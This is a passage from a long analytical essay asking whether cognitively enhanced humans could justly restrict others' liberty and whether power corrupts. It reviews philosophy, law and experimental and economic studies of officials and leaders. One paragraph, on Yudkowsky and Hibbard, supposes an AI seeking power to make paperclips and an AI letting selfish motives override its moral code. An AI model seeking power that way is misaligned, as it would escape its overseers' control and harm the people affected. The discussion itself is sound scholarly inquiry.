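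Daniel Wikler makes the most direct case for rule by the enhanced in his book chapter *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement* (2009). Hanson quotes it at length in *Future Incompetence* (2009). Wikler starts from the fact that most societies already restrict the freedom of adults judged unable to manage their own affairs, in order to protect them from serious harm. Courts may appoint a guardian to control such a person's money or choose where she lives.

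Wikler then asks why someone with a mild intellectual disability needs protection. She may manage well on certain farms but not in a city, with its leases, loans and swindlers. Her abilities are the same in both places, but she is incompetent in the city because the majority have arranged it to suit themselves. If most people became much more intelligent, they might arrange society to suit their new abilities, and people of today's average intelligence would be in her position. Wikler asks whether the enhanced would then be entitled to take away our rights, presumably with humane intentions, and answers, "In a word: yes."

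The economist Robin Hanson uses this question to test anyone who wants to restrict other people's choices for their own good. If they think their superior minds justify it, he argues, they should be willing to let enhanced people restrict their choices too.

### Is competence a fixed line?

In *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future*, Gentzel (2023) rejects Wikler's conclusion on classical liberal grounds. Classical liberalism allows competent people to restrict the freedom of incompetent people for their own good. But people of ordinary intelligence are competent, and would remain so however intelligent others became. Enhanced people would therefore have no right to manage their neighbours' lives, just as a professor has no right to manage her gardener's.

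This works only if the threshold for competence is fixed, and in practice it depends on what people have to do. Suppose, as a simple model, that people can manage their affairs if their ability at least matches the difficulty of ordinary life, and that society now sets that difficulty at an IQ of 70, which leaves about 2.3 per cent of people below the threshold. If an enhanced majority averaged 130, with the usual spread, and made life just hard enough that 2.3 per cent of them fell short, the threshold would rise to 100, and half of all unenhanced people would be below it. If enhancement raised the average by 50 points instead of 30, 91 per cent of unenhanced people would be below the threshold. With a gain of 7 points, roughly what embryo selection might offer at best, about 6 per cent would be.

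Real competence depends on much more than IQ, and an enhanced majority might prefer an easy life. Cleverer engineers have often made things simpler to use. Driving a car, for example, took far more skill in 1910 than it does now. Still, the model shows that Gentzel's principle would not protect unenhanced people if they accepted each rise in difficulty as a fact of life.

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity for a decision if she can't understand the relevant information, remember it long enough, weigh it up or communicate her choice. More people will fail this test when the decision is harder. But the failure must also result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, so healthy unenhanced people wouldn't legally lack capacity unless doctors came to regard ordinary intelligence as an impairment, which they might do if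 most people were enhanced.

The better reply to Wikler is that the enhanced majority would itself have made life so difficult for others. A landlord who takes the handrails off the stairs should put them back, not forbid his elderly tenants to leave their flats because they might fall. Likewise, an enhanced majority that made contracts too complicated for others would have to simplify them, allow time to cancel them or provide independent advice before it could justify taking away the right to sign them. Wikler says that nobody has an inalienable right to self-determination that would rule out every arrangement that disadvantages less able people. That may be true, since some arrangements bring enormous benefits and can't be made simple. But it would justify only those restrictions that remained necessary after the majority had done what it reasonably could to make life easier for others.

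Wikler's inference from incompetence to loss of liberty is also open to challenge. In *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, Culver and Gert argue that a patient's incompetence is not enough to justify overruling her refusal of treatment. But they also think that doctors may justifiably overrule some patients who are competent by many standard definitions, so unenhanced people could not rely on passing a competence test to protect their liberty.

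Even when someone needs protection, that protection can be narrow. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* criticises the legal tradition of treating competence as all or nothing, and recommends limited guardianship, under which a person gives up control only over the decisions she can't manage. An unenhanced man might need an adviser's approval to buy a complicated pension but still be free to vote, marry and refuse surgery. Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, likewise argue that respecting the decisions of people with marginal autonomy is compatible with protecting them from harm.

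The law in many countries has been moving further from the practice Wikler relies on. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, says that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention called on governments to stop having guardians decide for disabled people and instead to help them decide for themselves. Peru largely abolished guardianship for disabled adults in 2018. Critics reply that some people can't decide even with help. But if support should come first for someone with a severe disability, it should also come first for an accountant living among people with IQs of 150.

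In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, Bognar (2025) considers how an enhanced elite and an unenhanced underclass might emerge even in a decent liberal democracy, drawing on research into people's distrust of one another and resistance to knowledge. Such a society could have good laws on competence, but somebody would still have to apply them. In the American South, white registrars used literacy tests to decide who was fit to vote, and they often failed educated Black applicants while passing white ones who could barely read. Congress suspended the tests across much of the region in 1965.

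## Why might power corrupt, and would the reasons apply to enhanced minds?

Southern registrars could misuse literacy tests because the people they turned away had little means of punishing them. Enhanced officials might be equally safe from punishment, and according to a familiar saying, power would then corrupt them. Power corrupts people if holding it makes their motives or conduct worse. The idea is at least 2,400 years old, but its best-known advocates meant different things by it.

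### Plato, Kant and Acton

In *The Republic*, written in about 375 BC, Plato has a young man, Glaucon, tell the story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a gold ring on a corpse and becomes invisible when he turns its setting inwards. He gets himself sent to the king's court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon claims that a just man with the ring would act exactly like an unjust one. On this view, people agree to obey laws because they fear suffering wrong more than they want to do it, and anyone strong enough to ignore the agreement would be mad to keep it.

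Glaucon's brother Adeimantus extends the argument to intellect. He asks why anyone with "superiority of mind or person or rank or wealth" would honour justice instead of laughing at it. Neither brother believes the argument, and both want Socrates to refute it. He spends much of the remaining dialogue arguing that just people are happier. Plato thought philosophers should rule, after long training.

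Immanuel Kant disagreed. In his *Secret Article for Perpetual Peace*, added to his essay on peace in 1796, he wrote that nobody should want philosophers to become kings, because possessing power "inevitably corrupts the untrammeled judgment of reason". His concern was judgement rather than greed. His example was lawyers, whose symbols are the scales of right and the sword of justice. He wrote that a lawyer is tempted to throw the sword onto the scales when they don't tip the way he wants.

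Kant's remedy was for rulers to let philosophers speak freely and to learn from them without admitting it. Zhao (2025), in *Kant on the Political Obligation of Philosophers*, reports that some scholars think Kant was joking. Zhao takes the proposal seriously and reads "philosophers" as including anyone who speaks without holding authority. If Kant is right, great intelligence gives a ruler no special protection from corruption, because power damages the faculty that made her seem fit to rule.

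The saying comes from a quarrel between historians. Lord Acton, a Catholic and a liberal, criticised Mandell Creighton's history of the papacy in a journal that Creighton edited. Creighton printed the review but complained in private, according to First Things' *Power and corruption*. In his reply of 5 April 1887, which opens the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, Acton objected that Creighton had described the later medieval popes as tolerant and enlightened, although popes of that period had set up the Inquisition, with its own courts, officials and cruelties.

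Creighton thought historians should presume that popes and kings had done no wrong. Acton answered that any presumption should be against the powerful, and should grow with their power. He argued that historians had to hold such people responsible because no court could try them. He then wrote, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." Few historians have been willing to judge as severely as he did, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Lord's Judgment*.

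Acton was giving advice on how to judge rulers, and his letter contains little evidence that power changes them. He mentions that Elizabeth I reportedly asked a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots, but he doesn't compare her with ordinary people who had the same motive and opportunity. He also thought great men were almost always bad, even when they had influence but no office, which would apply to an enhanced adviser as much as to an enhanced president.

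### Four reasons for the same abuse

Suppose a town draws lots to decide who will allocate its council flats, and the job goes to Maria, a bus driver with a good reputation. She, or the kind of person who usually gets such a job, might abuse it for any of four reasons.

Power might change Maria's motives. She would start out fair, then come to enjoy having people plead with her, and after a year she might feel she deserved their presents. If her motives had really changed, some of the damage should remain after she went back to driving buses.

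Power might instead remove the penalties that had kept Maria's existing motives in check, as the ring did for Gyges. He may always have wanted the throne, and she may always have put her friends first. Keeping back the last loaf for a friend is kind in a shop assistant, but the same habit makes an official corrupt when she keeps back a flat. If this explanation is right, Maria would start favouring her friends in her first week and stop when an auditor arrived, while a lottery winner with no such wish would never begin. Econlib's *The Acton-Creighton Correspondence* imagines a judge who condemns a man out of prejudice, in a town where everyone else is just as prejudiced but can't act on it.

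The abuse might also come from the kind of person who usually seeks the job. If so, Maria should behave no worse than anyone else in the town, because she didn't seek it. The Athenians of Plato's time filled most public offices by lot and audited the holders afterwards, which guarded against both ambitious candidates and unpunished abuse.

Finally, Maria might hear less criticism. Applicants would praise her and her staff would keep their doubts to themselves, so her decisions could get worse even if she still meant well. Michael Nielsen argues in *a bias towards power* that deference harms powerful people because it deprives them of feedback and of a reason to improve their ideas. He suggests that this is why authors' early books are often better than the ones they write after becoming famous.

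These reasons can operate together, and all four could apply to enhanced people. Ordinary people might be unable to catch or criticise them, or might assume that someone so intelligent must be right. The first adults to choose enhancement might also be unusually ambitious. Whether power would change their motives depends on why it changes people's motives in general.

### An inherited weakness for power

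Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) that humans may have evolved to be corrupted by power. Suppose that men who gained power in early human groups could take more food and more wives, and so left more children. A man who admitted that he wanted power for this purpose would find few followers, and one who lied about it might give himself away. A man who sincerely believed that the present chief was corrupt, and that he himself would rule better, would be more convincing. If he then came to enjoy power and used it to benefit himself and his children, he would leave more descendants than an honest man who shared everything equally.

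Over many generations, this could leave people inclined to believe in their own good intentions while they seek power and to exploit it once they have it. A young rebel would have inherited the feelings of ancestors who rebelled sincerely and later used their power for their own benefit, and he would have no selfish plan, even an unconscious one.

There is some evidence for the starting point. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) combined results from those societies and found that higher-status men tended to have more reproductive success, with a correlation of 0.19. The link was about as strong among hunter-gatherers as among farmers, which weakens the objection that early human groups were too equal for rank to matter. But status in these studies included traits such as hunting skill, which can help a man have more children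 without his abusing anyone.

Little direct evidence supports the rest of the account. Nobody appears to have shown that sincere rebels win power more often than cynical ones, or identified an inherited trait that makes sincere rebels selfish once they win. Revolutions that replace one tyrant with another fit the theory, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that nobody could punish or contradict the new rulers. It is also hard to know how sincere a tyrant was when he was young.

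A comment on LessWrong's *Seq Rerun Why Does Power Corrupt?* suggests how to distinguish two of the explanations. Flattery could lead rulers into almost any kind of mistake, because flatterers will praise almost anything. An evolved disposition should instead lead rulers in very different societies to commit the same few abuses, such as taking many sexual partners.

Maximilien Robespierre fits the flattery explanation better than the evolutionary one. In 1791 he argued for abolishing the death penalty. By 1794 he was helping to direct the Terror, in which French revolutionary courts sentenced about 17,000 people to death. He changed after gaining power, but he kept renting rooms in a carpenter's house and died with little money and no known children. Yudkowsky could reply that an inherited disposition need not benefit everyone who has it. One case isn't enough to choose between the explanations,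 and many other rulers did enrich themselves and their families.

If Yudkowsky is right, enhanced humans would probably keep the tendency to be corrupted by power. Selecting embryos for high test scores doesn't remove that tendency unless the same genetic variants happen to affect it. An enhanced woman could also make a better case, to herself and to others, that her community needed her in charge.

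Yudkowsky's remedy is a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when the tribe really would benefit. A rule that covered only cases where the benefit merely seemed real wouldn't work, because everyone tempted to break it would insist that their case was different. Enhanced people might find the rule especially hard to accept, since some of them might be right that they would govern better.

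Yudkowsky thinks a mind with a different origin need not be corrupted by power. He describes the tendency as a specific biological adaptation, so he would no more expect a well-designed artificial intelligence to develop it than to start bleeding. But such a mind could still misuse power for other reasons. The paperclip machine would seek power to make more paperclips, without being corrupted. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) adds that even an AI that had discovered a moral code against harming people might let selfish motives outweigh it, as humans often do.

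### When wealth buys intelligence

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard fears that this human weakness will combine with a widening gap in intelligence. In *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, Hibbard (2008) points out that some people already have nearly a million times as much wealth as the average person, but can't yet buy a similar advantage in intelligence. His slide *Should Humans Become Super-intelligent Machines?* puts the highest human IQ at only twice the average, while the largest computers are 100,000 times the average size. IQ scores don't measure intelligence in multiples, so "twice" means little here, but he is right that people differ much less in intelligence than in wealth.

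Hibbard's *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence* describes how inequality might grow if people could buy larger brains. Wealthy people would buy more intelligence and use it to gain more wealth, so the gap would widen with each round.

Whether the wealth gap keeps growing depends on the returns from spending wealth on intelligence. In a simple model, one family starts out *g* times as rich as another, and each 1 per cent of extra wealth buys enough intelligence to make a family *k* per cent richer in the next round. After *n* rounds, the first family is *g* raised to the power *k*ⁿ times as rich as the second, so the gap widens only if *k* is greater than 1. If *g* is 10 and *k* is 1.2, the tenfold gap grows to about 300-fold in five rounds. If *k* is 0.5, the first family is only about 7 per cent richer after five rounds.

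For embryo selection, *k* is probably far below 1. Raising the expected gain from 7 IQ points to 14 would take nearly 600 embryos instead of ten, so the very rich can't buy much more than the moderately rich. Hibbard has in mind artificial brains that people could keep extending, as companies add computers to a data centre. Such brains might allow much higher returns, but nobody can measure those returns yet.

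Hibbard expects a large gap in intelligence to exclude most people from decisions even if nobody intends it. The most intelligent would speak languages that others could never learn, and would leave those people out of politics as adults now leave out children. He also measures intelligence by how many people a mind can know well, and puts the human limit at about 200. A mind that knew billions of people individually could predict how each would vote or spend, and what would change their minds.

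None of this requires anyone to become corrupt, but corruption would make it worse, because the people with the largest minds would still have human motives. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard therefore warns against relying on enhanced human brains to make advanced intelligence benevolent. He grants that some very rich people devote their lives to helping the poor, but expects many of the rich and powerful to want the largest brains for themselves.

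Hibbard wrote in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005) that people have to accept the competitive motives they evolved with, whereas engineers can choose a machine's motives. By 2008 he thought people might choose the motives of enhanced humans too. He proposed a bargain in which anyone who wanted far more than normal human intelligence would have to value the long-term life satisfaction of every other intelligent mind. The bargain would solve much of the problem if it worked, but nobody knows how to give a person such a value, and the people most tempted by power would have to agree to the treatment.

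### Would knowing themselves better help?

A person who expects power to corrupt her can set up safeguards before she gets it, much as Gandhi could set a limit before taking his first pill. Maria, for example, could ask the town to publish every decision she makes and to replace her after two years. A more intelligent person might foresee more of the ways she could go wrong and design better safeguards, but she might also be better at getting around them later.

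Self-knowledge helps less once the corruption has begun. On Yudkowsky's account, a corrupted judgement looks to the person making it like the way things are. More able people seem no better than others at noticing their own biases. Insight also wouldn't restrain someone like Gyges, who may have known what he wanted and been happy to take it.

Kant's remedy doesn't depend on the ruler's insight, because other people supply the judgement she has lost. But it works only if they have nothing to fear or hope for from her. If only other enhanced people could follow her reasoning, someone other than the ruler should choose which of them check it, preferably before she takes office and begins to lose patience with them.

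## Does power corrupt the people who hold it?

Experiments on power usually assign it at random, like the lottery that gave Maria her job. The people who get power are therefore, on average, no greedier than the rest, so if they behave worse, selection can't be the reason. But in most experiments they also face no penalty for misusing power, so abuse doesn't show that their motives have changed.

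### Managers with control over pay

In *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), the psychologist David Kipnis asked 28 business students to manage workers in another room. The workers were imaginary, and Kipnis had fixed their output in advance so that every manager saw the same work. Half of the managers could raise or cut a worker's pay or transfer him to another job, while the others could only try to persuade him.

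The managers who had these powers used them freely, and only 32 of their 198 attempts to influence a worker relied on persuasion (MacLellan, 2013, *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*). This is hardly corruption, since anyone who can offer a pay rise will be tempted to. Their opinions of the workers are better evidence of it. Managers with power rated identical work lower than managers without it did, and they were more likely to think that the workers were trying hard because of the pay rather than because they wanted to do well. When Kipnis asked if they would like to meet a worker for a coffee, 35 per cent said yes, compared with 79 per cent of the managers without power.

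One explanation is that a manager who gets results by offering money can't tell whether the worker would have tried just as hard without it. She may come to see him as someone who needs pushing, although she had nothing against him at the start. An enhanced engineer who checked all her colleagues' calculations could similarly make the mistake of crediting herself with everything they got right.

Each group had 14 managers, so the percentages for the coffee question represent five people and 11 people. If power made no difference, a gap at least that wide would still appear in about one experiment in 20. Four decades later, MacLellan searched for a published replication and found none. In MacLellan's small pilot study, managers with power used it in only one of 16 attempts to influence a worker. That is too little evidence to overturn Kipnis's result, but Kipnis's experiment was also too small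 to establish much.

### The Stanford prison study

In August 1971 Philip Zimbardo and his team at Stanford University turned a basement into a mock prison and randomly divided healthy young men into guards and prisoners. The guards made prisoners do push-ups, sleep on concrete and ask permission to use the toilet, and sometimes refused permission. Zimbardo had planned to run the study for two weeks but stopped it after six days. He concluded that the role of guard had brought out cruelty in ordinary people.

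Thibault Le Texier, a French researcher, went through the study's archives and interviewed 15 of the participants. In *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), he reported that the organisers had told the guards precisely how to treat the prisoners. The organisers had not told the guards that they were subjects too, so a guard could reasonably think his job was to help the scientists put pressure on the prisoners. Le Texier also found that the team had collected its data selectively and that participants hardly ever forgot they were taking part in a study.

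The young men may also have been unusual to begin with. Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland placed newspaper advertisements like Zimbardo's for *Revisiting the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2007). Men who answered an advertisement for a study "of prison life" scored higher on aggressiveness and authoritarianism, and lower on empathy, than men who answered one without those words. Random assignment made the guards similar to the prisoners, but it couldn't correct for any differences between the volunteers and other men.

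In 2018, Zimbardo insisted in *Statement from PHILIP ZIMBARDO* that none of the criticism altered his main conclusion. Two of his critics, Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher, had run their own mock prison for the BBC in 2001 without telling the guards how to behave. Their guards couldn't agree on how to use their authority, and the prisoners overthrew them. The two teams later reconciled, and Haney, Haslam and colleagues set out their common ground in *Consensus Statement on the Stanford Prison Experiment and BBC Prison Study*. Times Higher Education's *Re-engaging with the Stanford Prison Experiment* notes that they called both studies valid while admitting that both had methodological limitations.

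The Stanford study had no group of guards who received the same power without the coaching, so nobody can tell how much of the cruelty came from the power. In *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty*, Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel argue that roles rarely produce cruelty unless leaders persuade people that they belong to a group with a noble cause and that harsh treatment will advance it. If they are right, a community of enhanced people would be most dangerous when somebody convinced its members that they had a duty to rule others.

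### Drawing a letter on the forehead

Many later studies asked people to remember having power rather than giving them any. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006) asked 57 students to write about a time when they had power over someone, or a time when someone had power over them, and then to draw a capital E on their forehead as quickly as possible. A student who thinks of how the letter looks to others will draw it so that someone facing them can read it. Thirty-three per cent of those who remembered having power drew it the wrong way round for an onlooker, compared with 12 per cent of the others.

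The experiment had no neutral group, so even if the result is real, remembering powerlessness might have made people more attentive while remembering power had no effect. The result also failed to replicate in *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016), which repeated tests of ten psychological effects with about 2,700 students from 20 participant pools and a separate online sample. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a database of replications, records the outcome as a failure.

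In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) tried to replicate Galinsky's result in person and online. They found an odds ratio of 0.85, where 1 means no difference between the groups, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.33. Galinsky's percentages give an odds ratio of (0.33/0.67) / (0.12/0.88), or about 3.6, so an effect close to the original size is unlikely.

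Lammers, Galinsky and colleagues replied in 2017 that such effects shrink or even reverse when people find it hard to remember having power. A student who spends five minutes searching for an example may conclude that she is not a powerful person. This is plausible, and researchers can test it by asking people how hard the task was. But we are unlikely to learn much about a president, or about someone who has been the most capable person around since childhood, from an effect that disappears when people struggle to find a memory.

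### What happens to kindness on average

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results on whether temporary power changes how much people help, give or cooperate. The estimated effect (Hedges' *g*) was −0.03 standard deviations (SD) when people recalled having power (confidence interval −0.23 to 0.17) and −0.10 SD when the experiment gave them a powerful role (−0.35 to 0.15), where negative values mean that people with more power were less helpful. Neither effect is distinguishable from zero. If the true effect were −0.10 SD, a randomly chosen person with power would be less helpful than a randomly chosen person without it about 53 per cent of the time.

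These averages may combine opposite effects. Power made participants more helpful, by 0.75 SD, when other people could see what they did, and seemed to make them less helpful, by 0.37 SD, when nobody could see, although the interval for the second estimate just includes zero. Glaucon would have predicted roughly this pattern. Someone with power may have more reason to look generous in public and less reason to be generous in private.

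The difference between public and private behaviour needs confirmation. All ten results on public behaviour come from four papers or theses, and most of those studies were small. Some of the team's tables also mistakenly list a negative effect beside a confidence interval that is entirely positive. The near-zero averages are probably more reliable because they rest on many more experiments, but they would also be misleading if enough positive and negative signs had been swapped.

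Some research finds that power makes people more generous. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) compared how power and status, the respect a person gets from others, affect helpful acts that couldn't improve the helper's standing. It found that power encouraged these acts more than status did. So the simple claim that a little power makes people unkind has little support.

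### A theory of loosened restraint

Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed the most influential psychological theory of power in 2003. Psych Safety's *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* explains that they define power as a relative capacity to change other people's states by giving or withholding resources or by punishing them. Someone with power has more rewards within reach and fewer people to fear. Keltner's team argued that such people therefore pay more attention to what they want and less to what could go wrong, feel better, and act with less restraint, but the theory doesn't say that power makes them bad. People without power watch for threats and hold back.

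On this theory, what a powerful person does depends largely on what she already wanted to do. Suppose two teachers have just become heads of their schools. One has wanted for years to give free breakfasts to hungry children, and the other to get rid of a colleague he dislikes. Both may now act sooner and with fewer second thoughts.

*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis led by Tyler Sabey, tested the theory on 813 samples containing 269,534 people and found it well supported. Power was linked more strongly to boldness and the pursuit of rewards than to a loss of caution. *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), from the W. P. Carey School of Business, also reports that power influences behaviour more through feelings than through changes in how people think.

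An association between power and bold behaviour, even across hundreds of samples, doesn't show which came first. Confident people may feel powerful and act boldly whatever position they hold. Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, used 245 samples to separate people's actual positions from how powerful they felt. Feeling powerful predicted behaviour better than position did. A higher position made people bolder by making them feel powerful, but it also directly made them more restrained. Perhaps people in higher positions hold back because they know others are watching, as a new head teacher knows that parents are watching her.

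In a field experiment described by LSE, researchers studied 108 managers over ten workdays and, on half of those days, gave them a short task designed to make them feel powerful. On those days the managers tended to report treating colleagues worse, and also to feel that colleagues had been rude to them. The researchers compared each manager's reports on those days with his reports on the other days, so ambition or bad character can't explain the difference. But the managers reported on themselves, and feeling powerful might have made them more willing to admit to being rude.

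### Leaders who divide real money

In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan, Christian Zehnder, François Pralong and John Antonakis let each leader decide how much money he and his followers would receive. He could choose an option that was good for the group, or one that increased his own pay while reducing the total. Nobody could stop or punish him. The researchers varied how many followers each leader had and how many options he could choose from.

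In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders with more followers and leaders with more options were both more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. The second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders' decisions over time and measured their personality and hormones. Leaders with both a lot of power and high testosterone were the greediest. Honest leaders made fewer selfish decisions at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power.

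This experiment used real money and real power, so it is better evidence than studies using memories of power or letters drawn on foreheads, but it still doesn't isolate a change in motives. A leader with three followers can gain more from selfishness than a leader with one, because he has more people to take from. The behaviour of honest leaders over time is more suggestive, because someone who becomes greedier while the rules stay the same may be changing, though he may only be learning that nothing happens to him when he takes the money. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have had to take his power away and see whether he stayed greedy.

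In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found that the effect of power depended on moral identity, the importance a person gives to being caring, fair and generous. They asked 102 students to write about either a time when they felt powerful or an ordinary day. Each student could then take between zero and ten points from a shared pool of 500. Taking more points improved a student's chance of winning $100, but the pool would run out if everyone took a lot.

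Students who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points regardless of their moral identity, meaning how important morality was to them. Among students who wrote about power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5. In a separate survey of 173 working adults, those who felt powerful were more likely to report cheating their employers if they had a weak moral identity, but not if they had a strong one.

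This fits Keltner's theory, because power seems to have led people to act on motives they already had. It fits less well with the finding that honesty did not protect leaders from corruption. The experiment on leaders deserves more weight, since its participants held actual power and made repeated decisions. DeCelles and colleagues relied on the memory task that has replicated poorly, and a difference of one point each way among 102 students could easily shrink in a larger study.

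If moral identity does matter, the weak link between intelligence and kindness becomes more important. Enhanced people would be about as likely as anyone else to have a weak moral identity, and power might widen the difference between those who do and people who are more scrupulous.

### Are rich people more likely to cheat?

Wealth gives people some of the same freedom as power, because a rich person depends less on what others think. In *Higher Social Class Predicts Increased Unethical Behavior* (2012), Paul Piff and colleagues reported seven studies that all supported the claim in the title. Observers at a crossroads in California watched 274 cars and found that drivers of expensive ones were more likely to cut in out of turn. In the laboratory, students prompted to think of themselves as high in rank took more sweets from a jar meant for children. Richer participants were also more likely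 to lie about dice rolls to improve their chance of winning a prize.

All seven studies succeeded, which was itself a reason to doubt them. Small studies sometimes miss even a real effect, and the statistician Gregory Francis pointed out in 2012 that studies of this size should have failed more often. The team may have left unsuccessful studies unpublished, or it may have analysed its data in several ways and reported only the analyses that showed an effect.

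Later research has mostly found the opposite. James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop (2021), in *Higher Socioeconomic Status Does Not Predict Decreased Prosocial Behavior in a Field Experiment*, deliberately misdelivered envelopes to rich and poor Dutch households. The rich households were considerably more likely to send them on. The poor households may have had less time or money rather than been less honest, but the result does not support the idea that wealth makes people selfish. Junhui Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Class and Prosociality*, combined more than 400 studies and found that people of higher social class were very slightly more helpful.

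None of these comparisons settles what wealth does to a person. Considerate, reliable people may find it easier to become rich, so the rich could compare well with others even if wealth had made them less kind. But Piff's result is not a safe basis for predicting how an enhanced elite would behave.

### Officials without penalties

Diplomats, mayors and ministers hold power for years and control real money. They don't get that power at random, so economists look for rules and accidents that can partly substitute for an experiment.

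Immunity from prosecution once let diplomats at the United Nations ignore New York's parking fines. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, they ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (2007), Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel compared diplomats from different countries. Kuwait's diplomats averaged nearly 250 unpaid tickets each per year, while Sweden's and Norway's had none. Diplomats from countries rated more corrupt in independent surveys tended to leave more tickets unpaid.

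These diplomats all had the same immunity in the same city, so a lack of penalties can't explain why they differed. They seem to have brought their standards with them. Some of the difference may reflect whom each government chose to send, since a minister who gives diplomatic posts to his friends won't send a typical sample of his country's people. In late 2002 the city began removing the special number plates from cars with more than three unpaid tickets, and violations fell by about 98 per cent without any need to reform the diplomats' character.

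In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan studied mayors in 476 Brazilian municipalities. From 2003 the federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and sent auditors to examine how they had spent federal money. Mayors could serve no more than two terms in a row, so only first-term mayors had to think about the next election. Mayors who could stand again misappropriated 27 per cent less than those who couldn't.

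Second-term mayors also differ from first-term mayors in other ways. They have had longer for power to change them, and longer to learn which contractors will pay a bribe. They have also won twice, so they may be unusually skilled politicians. To account for skill, Ferraz and Finan compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who later won re-election. To account for experience, they compared them with first-term mayors who had held political office before. The difference in corruption remained in both comparisons, so the most likely cause is that second-term mayors did not face another election. The difference was also larger where courts were less likely to punish corruption and voters had less access to information, so elections seem to matter most where other checks are weak.

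Eric Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) found in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* that a past audit also reduced later corruption by 8 per cent and made later legal action 20 per cent more likely. They compared municipalities that the lottery had picked before with those it was picking for the first time. Because the picks were random, the two groups should otherwise have been alike.

A past audit could reduce corruption by making mayors fear prosecution or other costs besides losing an election, by making them worry about voters, or by getting corrupt mayors replaced with honest ones. Avis and colleagues used a mathematical model of mayors' and voters' choices to separate these effects, and estimated that the first accounted for most of the reduction. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but the 8 per cent figure comes directly from the lottery.

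An experiment in Indonesia produced a larger effect by announcing audits in advance. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Benjamin Olken (2007) studied road building in 608 villages, where about 28 per cent of the reported spending couldn't be found in the finished roads. Officials in some randomly chosen villages learned that an audit was certain, when the usual chance was about 4 per cent. Missing spending fell by 8 percentage points, which is a considerable saving, but officials who knew auditors were coming still failed to account for about a fifth of the money.

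### More time in office

Penalties explain much of this misconduct, but power could also change people slowly. Decio Coviello and Stefano Gagliarducci (2017), in *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*, asked whether Italian mayors managed public contracts worse the longer they stayed in office. Towns that keep re-electing a mayor may differ from towns that don't, so they compared towns where the sitting mayor had barely won with towns where he had barely lost. A town where he got 50.5 per cent of the vote is probably much like one where he got 49.5, except that it has an experienced mayor instead of a new one.

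They also used a quirk in Italian law. The two-term limit introduced for mayors in 1993 didn't count terms already served, so some mayors could stay for an extra term because of when they had first taken office, not because of their talent or honesty.

Both methods showed that more time in office led to worse contracts. Fewer firms bid, the town paid more, and the winner was more often a local firm or one that had won before. Coviello and Gagliarducci think the most likely explanation is that officials and local firms gradually learned to collude. A mayor might also reasonably rehire builders who had proved reliable, but that wouldn't explain why fewer firms bid and the town paid more.

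Of the findings in these studies, this one comes closest to showing that holding power makes conduct worse. But the mayor's motives may not have changed. A mayor who was always willing to do favours for builders would still need time to learn which builders would return them. A close election also doesn't make the two mayors alike. Sitting mayors have advantages in a campaign, so one who barely wins may be a weaker candidate than the challenger he beats.

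### Who goes looking for office

Government jobs can disproportionately attract either dishonest or honest people. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, asked Indian students to roll a die many times in private and report the results, with more money for higher numbers. A student who reported far more sixes than expected by chance had probably cheated. Students who appeared to cheat were more likely to want a government job. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, used a similar game in Denmark, where government is much less corrupt, and found that honest students were more attracted to public service.

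A dishonest person presumably has more to gain from public office where bribes are common. Enhancement would similarly attract those who wanted power over others if people expected it to bring that power easily, but it might attract people who liked research if they expected it to bring long hours in a laboratory.

One way to remove the selection effect is to compare people who all wanted power. *The Private Returns to Public Office* (Fisman, Schulz and Vig, 2014) compares winners and runners-up in Indian elections, using the statements of wealth that candidates must publish. Winners' assets grew 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster. Most of the gain came from those who became government ministers, whose assets grew 13 to 29 points faster than those of the candidates who lost. Ordinary members of parliament, who had a title but controlled little money, gained much less.

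This shows that high office was profitable, but doesn't prove that any particular minister took bribes. Some could have earned the money legally through better information or business contacts. It also doesn't show whether office changed their motives, since many runners-up might have done the same if they had won.

### From temporary power to a lasting advantage

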